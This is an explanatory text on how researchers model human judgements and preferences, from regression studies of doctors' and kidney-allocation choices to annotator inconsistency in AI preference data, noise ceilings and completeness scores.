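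C is higher when judges have to find the features themselves, as a doctor does when looking at a slide. It averages 0.13 in those tasks, against 0.03 when the experimenter supplies the values. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges relied on information that the researchers hadn't put in their models. A comparison among tasks with more than three features supports this. Judges who found their own features had a worse linear fit than judges who were given a list (0.75 against 0.83), but they were more accurate (0.62 against 0.46). Extra noise would have lowered accuracy as well as fit. But the two groups faced different tasks, so some of the accuracy gap may reflect easier problems.

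People may also switch between features that carry much the same information. For example, a judge might look at a patient's weight one day and their appetite another day. A regression gives each feature one fixed coefficient, so it misses this switching and treats some of it as unexplained variation. Karelaia and Hogarth list this among the main limitations of the method.

### How a weighted sum hides interactions

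In a *configural judgement*, the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. Psychologists in the 1960s expected to find many such judgements, because experts said they looked at the whole pattern of a case. The regressions showed few. But a weighted sum can fit a configural rule very well, as a small example shows.

Suppose a judge rates each patient by multiplying the life years they would gain (*x*) by the chance that their body accepts the kidney (*y*), with each scored 1, 2 or 3. The weighted sum closest to this rule is 2*x* + 2*y* − 4. The table shows the judge's ratings, with the weighted sum's predictions in brackets.

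| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| **x = 2** | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| **x = 3** | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The ratings average 4, and their squared distances from 4 add up to 52. The weighted sum is off by 1 in each of the four corners and exactly right elsewhere, so its squared errors add up to 4. It therefore explains 1 − 4/52, or 92%, of the variance, and its correlation with the ratings is 0.96. Kaufmann and colleagues' corrected linear fit for medical judges is also 0.96, so those doctors could have been multiplying rather than adding.

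The good fit depends on a higher *x* being better at every value of *y*. If both features ran from −1 to 1, a higher *x* would raise the rating when *y* is positive and lower it when *y* is negative. The best weighted sum would then predict zero for every case and explain none of the variance.

*The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* describes a situation between these extremes. One clue points to the right answer 70% of the time. A second clue is useless by itself but shows how far to trust the first. The first clue is right 90% of the time when the second has one value and 50% when it has the other. Someone who used both clues perfectly would appear in a regression to ignore the second. If they reported the exact probabilities, and all combinations of clues were equally common, a weighted sum of the clues would explain half the variance in their answers.

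Early researchers knew they needed a better test than overall fit. In 1968 Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer had radiologists judge from signs on an X-ray whether stomach ulcers were malignant. They analysed the answers using analysis of variance, which measures the effect of each feature and each interaction separately. The radiologists did use some configural rules, but the largest interaction accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a radiologist's answers, compared with 8% for the interaction in the multiplication example. Slovic then applied the same technique to two stockbrokers who rated stocks using 11 factors, and found substantial configural judgement in both.

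Lewis Goldberg, at the same research institute in Oregon, studied clinicians who used a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis. The variation in the clinicians' judgements that his linear models didn't explain correlated with the unexplained variation in the true diagnoses, so part of what the models missed was real skill. Even so, Goldberg found that the models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

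Benjamin Kleinmuntz instead collected diagnosticians' own accounts of their reasoning and turned them into a computer program, a complicated tree of sequential rules. The tree and the weighted sum may describe the same person. They differ most on unusual combinations of features, which are rare in an ordinary sample of cases.

### Crude weights also predict well

A good fit is weak evidence about interactions, and even weaker evidence about the exact weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "improper" if its weights were not chosen to give the best predictions. The simplest kind gives every feature the same weight. Dawes found that even these models beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes such as students' grades.

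His most memorable example, retold in Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026), uses two features. It predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In one set of data, this rule was right about 40 of 42 couples, including all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones.

Equal weights work because very different weights often produce similar totals. Suppose a judge gives one feature twice as much weight as another, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. The judge's totals and the equal-weight totals then have a correlation of (2 + 1)/(√5 × √2), or about 0.95. A model can therefore be wrong about the relative weights by a factor of two and still predict the ratings closely. The error becomes obvious only when the features favour different options, as in the kidney pair, where four rows favour each patient.

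Rare features cause a similar problem. Suppose a detail appears in one case in a thousand, such as the patient being the only possible carer for a disabled child, and changes the score by three times the standard deviation of everything else. That is a very large effect, but the detail would still account for less than 1% of the variance, and a researcher with sixty cases would probably never see it.

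Harford warns that researchers should ask couples about the quality of their relationship before asking how often they have sex and how often they fight, because counting can change the answer. One woman decided to file for divorce after adding up the two.

### Large features that people overlook

People can also fail to respond to a feature that is big, simple and apparently important. In the classic case, *scope neglect*, people's answers barely change with the size of the problem. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

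A value function fitted to those answers would give almost no weight to the number of birds. Few people would accept that as a description of their values if they saw all three numbers together, but each person saw only one. Critics have pointed out that the survey also described the numbers as shares of the bird population: much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%. Respondents who paid attention to the shares had reason to treat all three as small. The economist Richard Carson has argued that in most surveys of this kind people offer more money for larger benefits, so scope neglect is common but far from universal.

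Economists have found a related pattern in choice surveys, where people choose between options that differ on several listed attributes, such as the cost and duration of a journey. Many respondents ignore some of the attributes, a behaviour called *attribute non-attendance*. David Hensher, John Rose and William Greene asked commuters which attributes they had ignored, and found that the estimated value of travel time changed when they accounted for the answers in their model. Such self-reports aren't fully reliable. In later work, Stephane Hess and Hensher found that people who said they had ignored an attribute often still gave it some weight, though less than others did.

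Pooled weights are hard to interpret when some respondents ignore an attribute, which is called attribute non-attendance. If half the respondents ignore waiting time and the other half give it a weight of 2, pooling their ratings will give a weight of about 1, which fits neither group. People may also skip an attribute to save effort while still caring about it, as Aronowitz's account implies, so survey data showing that people use few features is weak evidence that their values are simple.

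### Features in AI preference data

In all of these studies, the researcher chooses the features in advance, so the results miss any feature that judges use but the researcher didn't think of. With AI preference data, by contrast, annotators read whole answers, and a computer can search the text for features afterwards.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this for seven datasets in which people chose between two answers to the same prompt. They leave out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so that the choices depend on taste rather than correctness. Their method has three steps.

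They first turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a short list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. It learns 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair of answers.

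The features start as unlabelled numbers. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another language model uses the description to label 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its actual values.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding answer length constant. This is policy capturing again, but the features come from the data and a large group of annotators replaces the single judge. In the votes on LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31 points.

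Movva and colleagues test how much of people's choices the 32 features capture by comparing the features' predictions with those of a reward model that reads the full text. They measure performance by the *AUC*. Given one pair of answers that A won and another that B won, the AUC is the chance that a model gives A better odds of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

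| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (chatbot votes) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (answers with diverse values) | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (comments and upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
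| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is a lot for so few features. When the researchers varied the number of features from 16 to 128, the predictions did not improve beyond 32. The longer lists did contain new distinctions. For Community Alignment, the number of clearly different features rose from 24 to 72, but the extra ones did not measurably improve the predictions.

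The remaining third is evidence that human judgements use more than the 32 features. A reward model can't predict a fresh random draw in an answer it hasn't seen, so its lead over the 32 features must come from something that repeats. On average, about a third of that lead disappears when the regression uses the full embedding instead of the 32 features. The rest comes from things in the text that a weighted sum of the embedding misses, such as interactions or whether an answer is right for its prompt. In HH-RLHF, where the 32 features do worst, they miss most of what the reward model can predict.

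How much a feature matters depends partly on the prompt. Adding interactions between prompt and answer to the embedding model raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The average gain across the datasets was under 0.01, and the early studies of doctors also found only small interactions. But the effect of the prompt can be large in particular cases. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The likely reason is that the topic was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model that learned to penalise every mention of sustainability would misjudge answers to questions about recycling.

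People's preferences also differ. Annotators in Community Alignment mostly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. In pooled data, that minority's preference looks like noise, just like that of the chatbot users who needed the Pell Grant. Giving each annotator a personal weight for this one feature improved the predictions by at most about 1%.

The features only correlate with annotators' choices, so an annotator who chose the answer with headings may really have liked its clear organisation. The annotators' own explanations give some evidence that the features reflect their reasons. In 5,000 pairs for which annotators explained their choice, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

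None of the models has an AUC close to 1. Movva and colleagues treat the reward model as an estimate of the best possible prediction, because human comparisons are noisy. Consistent with that view, a larger reward model predicted about the same share of choices correctly on Community Alignment (68.7%, against 68.6%). But both models were trained on the same data, without information about who the annotators were, so they could have missed the same patterns. The share of the remaining error that is noise depends on how often the annotators would repeat their own choices.

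The features that a dataset can reveal also depend on which answers people had to choose between. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, nobody can express a preference about formality. PRISM uses answers from 21 language models, and the pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, which differ mostly in content, such as luxury or budget travel. Annotators in both projects received the same instructions for starting a conversation, but their choices appear to depend on quite different features.

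## How often people change their answer to the same question

When researchers ask people the same question more than once, people almost never change their answer if one option is plainly better, but fairly often do if the options are close in value.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues recruited people online to compare pairs of kidney patients, 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers reshuffled the layout each time to make these pairs harder to recognise. They ran two such studies and analysed 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, leaving out anyone who answered fewer than 300 of the 600 questions.

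Their measure is *response stability*:

stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times the person saw the pair

The usual patient is whichever one the person chose more often. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable.

In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious winner. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 5 years and had none. Stability on these three pairs was at least 99%. The other three pairs divided the participants, and stability on them was 86–88%. In the first study, stability was 90% on the only pair that divided people as much. So on controversial pairs people departed from their usual answer about 10–14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 10–18%, a wider range than its tables show.

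Keswani and colleagues ran a similar but much larger study with 1,410 participants, of whom 404 completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart. Participants saw the same six pairs twice in each session, including the pair in which patient A has the longer wait and patient B has the two past crimes. The paper's text describes stability as the share of answers that differ from a person's usual one, but its formula is the one above, which gives the share that match. The reported averages of 6–20%, depending on the pair, are therefore the shares of answers that differed from a person's usual choice. People were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

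The measure makes people look steadier than they are. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Even random answers would average above 50% stability, because the researcher identifies the usual answer after seeing all the answers. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the same pair six times, twice in each of three sessions, would have an average stability of 66%. So for someone who attended three sessions, 20% instability is more than halfway to the 34% expected from coin tosses.

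### What goes with a changed answer

Accidental clicks explain very little of the inconsistency. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain much either, since people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones on all three controversial pairs (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, for example). The number of differences between the patients mattered less than one might expect, since the obvious pair described above differed in five features, as did all three controversial pairs.

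How close the two patients' scores were mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used those weights to score both patients, and compared the gap between the scores with how stable the person's answers were. On the controversial pairs the correlation was 0.43. The method may produce some of this correlation, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those on the repeated pairs, and changing an answer on a pair pulls its two scores together.

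Keswani and colleagues avoided that problem by fitting the weights only to the other pairs, and they also found that people changed their answers more often when the choice was closer. But they didn't put everyone's weights on a common scale, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Logistic regression gives small weights to anyone who answers erratically, so without rescaling, every pair looks close for that person. The link between close choices and changed answers is probably real, because both studies found it and neither has the other's flaw.

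Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it correlates with difficulty and other signs of how people deliberate. The correlation with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because under the logistic rule noise alone produces more changes when the options are close in value. A chooser picks the lower-valued option 12% of the time when the values differ by 2, and picks each option half the time when the values are equal.

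They also found that people who used more features gave less stable answers. They measured feature use by the *entropy* of each person's feature importances, −Σ p ln p, where p is a feature's share of the total importance. It is zero for someone who uses a single feature and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. In their regression, stability falls by 0.117 for each unit of entropy, so a move from two equally important features to four predicts a drop of 8 percentage points. But unstable answers may partly cause the higher entropy, because random answers leave small accidental importances on all eight features and so make an erratic person seem to use many.

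### Four groups of choosers

Sixty answers are enough to fit a rough model of one person's choices in one session. If the person follows the same rule throughout, the models from different sessions should make similar predictions. Boerstler and colleagues found that these models made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without errors, the figure was still only about 88%, because sixty answers don't fully determine a rule. Real people's inconsistency therefore lowered the figure by about 8 percentage points.

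Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models used to measure self-agreement were each based on one session and so contained more error, while the models used to compare different people were each based on all of a person's sessions.

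Keswani and colleagues combined this kind of measure with response stability. They divided participants at the median of each and described how the resulting groups changed over time:

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Fitted models | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | steadier | steadier | Used few features and relied more and more on the main one |
| 2 | 49 | steadier | less steady | Began with more features, then moved the same way |
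| 3 | 55 | less steady | steadier | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| 4 | 153 | less steady | less steady | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

The first two groups may have grown tired and started relying on one feature, or they may have learned from practice what they cared about most. People in the third group may have complicated views or may still be forming their views. The fourth group, which answered faster than the third, may have treated each pair as a separate problem or answered partly at random. Keswani and colleagues say that we can't tell from choices alone which of these happened, let alone whether a change was legitimate.

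The evidence for distinct mechanisms is weaker than the division into four groups suggests. Splitting participants at the median labels half of them unstable, however stable they all are. The two measures also have a correlation of 0.65, so three quarters of the participants fall into the first or fourth group, and these groups may just be two ends of one scale. The researchers' main evidence about the fourth group is a measure of shifting importance that rises steeply across sessions. But this measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can't fall for anyone, and random answers would also make the fitted importances change.

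### Moral dilemmas a week apart

As with kidney allocation, people change their answers to *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. For example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Psychologists gave six such dilemmas to 288 people, who rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should act. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

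The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. Retest correlations for other moral questionnaires range from 0.44 to 0.82. On the average dilemma, about half the participants moved their rating, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Another 6% moved to the neutral midpoint and 5% away from it.

Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a judgement before were more likely to change again, whereas a considered change of mind should usually last. About 16% of them said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their mind, and they made less than a fifth of the changes.

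### Chatbot answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest of the kind of judgement that developers use in RLHF. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75, or 68%.

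People kept strong preferences more often than slight ones. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". This agrees with the kidney studies, but a gap of 15 points could easily arise by chance with so few cases. The scoring also favours strong preferences, because a slight preference counts as changed if it moves one step on the scale, to "about the same", while a strong one has to move two.

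The studies are easier to compare if each result is converted to the chance that a person gives different answers when asked the same question twice. For the kidney pairs, stability averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.14 across people, so this chance is roughly 2 × (0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14²), or about 20%.

| Question | Time between answers | Chance of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney pairs with an obvious winner | up to two weeks | 1–2% |
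| Kidney pairs that divide people | up to two weeks | about 20% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 14% change sides, or 25% with moves to and from neutral |
| Chatbot answers | 3 days | 32%, with moves to neutral |

Even for the same people in the same study, the noise level varies more than tenfold depending on the pair of patients, so no single figure can describe the noise in human judgement.

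### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. He inferred that many respondents had no opinion to report. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, later researchers proposed that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the pattern of answers.

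In the simplest version of this account, each person either has a firm answer to a question or tosses a coin. The kidney data don't fit that version well. On one of the controversial pairs, average stability was 86%. This would be the average if about a third of the participants tossed coins and the rest always gave the same answer, but individual scores would then have a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. Many participants must have leaned towards one patient without being certain.

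The idea that people construct their preferences explains such leanings better. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people do this because they don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. His evidence included *preference reversals*, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had documented in 1971. In a preference reversal, a person chooses A over B but gives B the higher number when asked to rate them. The two questions lead people to think about the same options differently, and so to rank them differently.

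The political scientist John Zaller described the process as sampling. A person holds many considerations about an issue, and their answer depends on which of them come to mind. Suppose that seven in ten of the considerations that occur to the chooser favour patient A. If the chooser acts on the first one, A gets the kidney 70% of the time, and two answers will differ 42% of the time. If the chooser waits for three considerations and follows the majority, A gets the kidney 78% of the time, and two answers will differ 34% of the time. If the considerations were evenly balanced, waiting for more of them would not make the answers more stable.

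A non-attitude, where someone has no preference, can look identical in the data to a constructed preference. Averaging many of the person's answers shows which way they lean if their preference is constructed, but shows nothing if they have no preference.

### Sorting inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to classify the answers of annotators, and suggest a different treatment for each type:

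| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference built on the spot | Different answers when the wording or context changes | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
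| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Similar answers across occasions and wordings | Use it for training |

Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, and the researcher will mistake their different interpretations for different preferences.

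They tried the scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers during their own conversations. They found 44 cases where someone had rated the same answer to the same message from the same chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the most striking case, a person wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied by offering help, and the person rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

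Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Four cases were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's message. The last was a genuine but unsettled preference.

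The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Someone who gave "Hello" a score of 80 every time, for example, isn't among the 44. The paper also gives conflicting figures for overall inconsistency. In the main text, 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM have scores at least 15 points apart, while a check in the appendix puts the rate at about 54%.

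Ghafouri and colleagues also categorised inconsistent ratings partly by the content of the item. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange, and decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks. All 18 inconsistent ratings of such exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it results largely from how they assigned the categories.

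Some of these ratings may also differ because of what came earlier in the conversation. The 44 cases have the same message, reply and chatbot, but not necessarily the same conversation before them. For example, one annotator gave 100 and then 50 to a chatbot's polite response to thanks for its advice. The annotator may have been scoring the advice, which would make the earlier conversation an omitted feature.

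### When the wording or the medium changes

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that meant the same thing. Two of them asked, in slightly different technical terms, how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One annotator gave the first a rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0. Across three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

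They attribute these gaps to constructed preferences that respond to surface wording. But each annotator saw the two wordings on different occasions, so a lapse of attention could produce the same gap. The averages are more informative. The first reactor request averaged 80 and the second 65, so the wording shifted ratings in a common direction. Two requests about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The wording of these requests had no shared effect, and the changes could be noise or differences in how individuals read the text.

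Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM and had one group of people read them while another group heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people rated each version. The answer with the higher average rating was the same in text and audio for only 53 of the 100 pairs, close to the 50 expected by chance. Both groups gave longer answers higher ratings, but this tendency was stronger among those who read them.

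Different people read and listened, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their own answer. Two groups of nine readers would also disagree on some pairs. Broukhim and colleagues estimate the reliability of the average ratings at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the gap between the ratings of the two answers in a pair were equally reliable, two groups with identical tastes would pick the same winner about 78% of the time. That is well above 53%, so the medium probably matters. However, the gap may be less reliable than the ratings, because some of the agreement among raters could come from differences between prompts.

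### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with the average rating. The researchers conclude that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise.

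The upper limit of the scale could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose two annotators are equally erratic, each adding a random amount between −20 and +20 to a stable opinion. The first thinks a set of requests deserves 50 and gives scores from 30 to 70. Two of these scores will differ by at least 15 points 39% of the time. The second thinks the requests deserve 100, the highest possible score, so half the scores are exactly 100 and the rest lie between 80 and 100. Two of these will differ by at least 15 points only 14% of the time. A filter for inconsistency would remove the first annotator and keep the second, which would raise the average harm rating.

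The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, the ratings averaged 6, and only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

The 18.6% also needs a baseline, because when only a few people decide a verdict, removing some of them at random will sometimes change it. A fair comparison would remove the same number of annotators at random and count how many verdicts change. Consistent annotators are also not necessarily right, since someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent.

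Developers couldn't easily avoid inconsistent answers by choosing different annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were. They leave open whether excluding inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model.

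## Telling noise apart from detail the model has missed

Suppose a model of one person's kidney choices predicts 80% of that person's new choices. In the other 20%, the person may have answered inconsistently or responded consistently to something the model leaves out. Researchers can estimate how much of each there is by repeating some questions.

1. Ask the same person some of the questions more than once, spaced out and mixed in with others.
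2. Use the share of repeated answers that match to estimate the *noise ceiling*, which is the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting this person's answers.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, and a flexible one, such as a neural network, and test both on answers that neither has seen.
4. Compare the two accuracies with each other and with the ceiling.

In a hypothetical example, the simple model reaches 76%, the flexible model 80% and the ceiling is 90%. The 4 points between the models come from interactions and other patterns in the recorded features that a weighted sum can't express. The 10 points between the flexible model and the ceiling come from unrecorded features, or from patterns that the flexible model had too little data to learn. The remaining 10 points, between the ceiling and 100%, are noise.

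### From repeat agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a person answers a two-option question independently each time, giving their favoured answer with probability *p*, which is at least one half. A model is most accurate if it always predicts the favoured answer, so the ceiling on its accuracy for this question is *p*.

Nobody can observe *p* directly, but a researcher can observe whether two answers match. They match if both are the favoured answer, which has probability *p* × *p*, or if both are the other one, which has probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). Therefore

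repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives

p = ½ + ½ × √(2 × agreement − 1)

If agreement is 0.82, the square root is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.90. The ceiling is higher than the agreement because the model always predicts the favoured answer, while either of the two answers being compared can differ from it.

The formula works for one question, but it can give too high a ceiling when applied to an average over many. Suppose someone answers 100 kidney pairs twice and gives matching answers on 82 of them. If all the pairs are alike, the ceiling is 0.90. But the person might always give the same answer on 64 pairs and toss a coin on the other 36. The coin tosses would match half the time, so the expected number of matches would still be 64 + 18 = 82. The best possible model would then get the 64 pairs right and, on average, half of the 36, so the ceiling would be 0.82.

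| | All pairs alike | 64% certain, 36% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Average repeat agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Possible gain over guessing | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of that gain captured by a model with accuracy 0.80 | 75% | 94% |

An analyst who believes the first column will look for the children's ages, while one who believes the second will stop because there is almost nothing left to find.

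These two cases are the extremes. We can write each question's *p* as ½ + *q*, where *q* lies between 0 and ½. The agreement for that question is then ½ + 2*q*² and its ceiling is ½ + *q*. Average agreement determines the average of *q*² but not the average of *q*. For a given average of *q*², the average of *q* is largest when every question has the same *q* and smallest when every *q* is either 0 or ½. So from an average agreement of 0.82, the researcher can conclude only that the ceiling is in the range from 0.82 to 0.90.

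The same uncertainty applies to reward models. In the small chatbot retest, people kept 68% of their preferences, so the highest accuracy a model could achieve in predicting their choices is between 68% and 80%. Movva and colleagues' larger reward model predicted 68.7% of choices in a different dataset. If those annotators were equally consistent, the model may have achieved practically all of the possible improvement over chance, or only about 62% of it.

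Researchers therefore need to measure agreement question by question, or at least separately for easy and hard questions, since the two differed so much in the kidney studies. Two or three answers to each question are not enough. In the invented example, all three answers would match on 73% of the pairs in both cases. Four answers begin to distinguish the cases, because the person would split two against two on about 5% of the pairs if all were alike, and on 13.5% if some were coin tosses.

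### Completeness

Economists have turned the comparison between a model and its ceiling into a standard score. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the *completeness* of a theory as

(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A theory's completeness score is 0% if it does no better than the naive guess and 100% if it captures everything predictable. The shares in the last row of the table above are completeness scores, with a coin toss as the naive guess.

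They estimate the lowest achievable error with a *lookup table*. The table has one row for each distinct question, and its prediction is the average or most common answer that people gave in one part of the data. They then test those predictions on the rest. A lookup table makes no assumption about which features matter or how they combine, so with enough answers per question, no model using the same information can beat it.

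Fudenberg and colleagues applied the score in three domains. In the first, 179 Swiss students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. In the second, people chose a move in a game they had never played, in which each player had three possible moves. In the third, 471 people made up strings of eight coin tosses that were supposed to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth toss from the first seven.

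| Domain | Best theory tested | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games without a plainly bad move | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Made-up coin tosses | Expecting streaks to reverse | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The errors for games are shares of wrong predictions, and the others are average squared errors. In cumulative prospect theory, people distort both the payoffs and the probabilities. Expected utility theory, in which people distort only the payoffs, scored 11% on the same lotteries. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players think a few steps ahead and expect others to think fewer steps ahead. For every game in the data, it predicted the move that does best against an opponent who chooses at random.

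The size of the error says little about how much a theory has missed. Prospect theory's error on the lotteries is still about two thirds of the naive one, yet only a sliver of it is detail that a better formula could recover from the payoffs and probabilities. The coin tosses are nearly all noise, since even the lookup table improves on guessing by only 0.0059. But most of the little that is predictable has escaped the theories. (The paper's introduction gives 24% for the best coin-toss theory, while its results give 14%.)

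A theory can score low because it lacks features or because it combines them badly. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, an earlier version of the paper, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) tried to find out which was true for the coin tosses. They gave standard machine-learning methods the features that earlier researchers had proposed, and the predictions came close to the lookup table's. So researchers had roughly the right features but were combining them poorly. The later paper adds that a table using only the number of heads in the first seven tosses is 59% complete, about four times the best theory's score.

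Completeness also depends on which questions the researcher asks. The cognitive hierarchy model is 97% complete on games where one move does much better than the rest against a random opponent. Almost any value model would score high on a kidney survey made up mostly of pairs with an obvious choice. A model can also score high because it is flexible, even if it doesn't describe how people think. Fudenberg and colleagues say they can't tell whether prospect theory matches how people think about lotteries or its four adjustable numbers let it imitate many different lookup tables.

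When there are too few answers to each question for a lookup table, researchers can use a flexible model as the benchmark instead. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, using 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two moves for each player. Relative to their neural network, the classic Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other, was 22% complete. A model with one fixed level of noise, limited foresight and some dislike of risk reached 82%. A model that kept the depth of reasoning fixed but let the noise levels vary from game to game reached 96%. Much of what the fixed-noise model missed was therefore a pattern in the noise, as people chose more erratically in complicated games.

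But a network may also miss something, so its accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. Completeness scores that treat it as the maximum are therefore likely to be too high.

### What small datasets hid

Flexible models need a lot of data to learn from noisy answers. Until recently, studies of *risky choice*, in which people choose between two gambles, had too little data for the comparison in step 3 to be very informative. Influential papers used a few dozen pairs of gambles. As Ho and Griffiths (2021) recount in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a 2015 prediction competition supplied 90 pairs, and psychologists' models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning.

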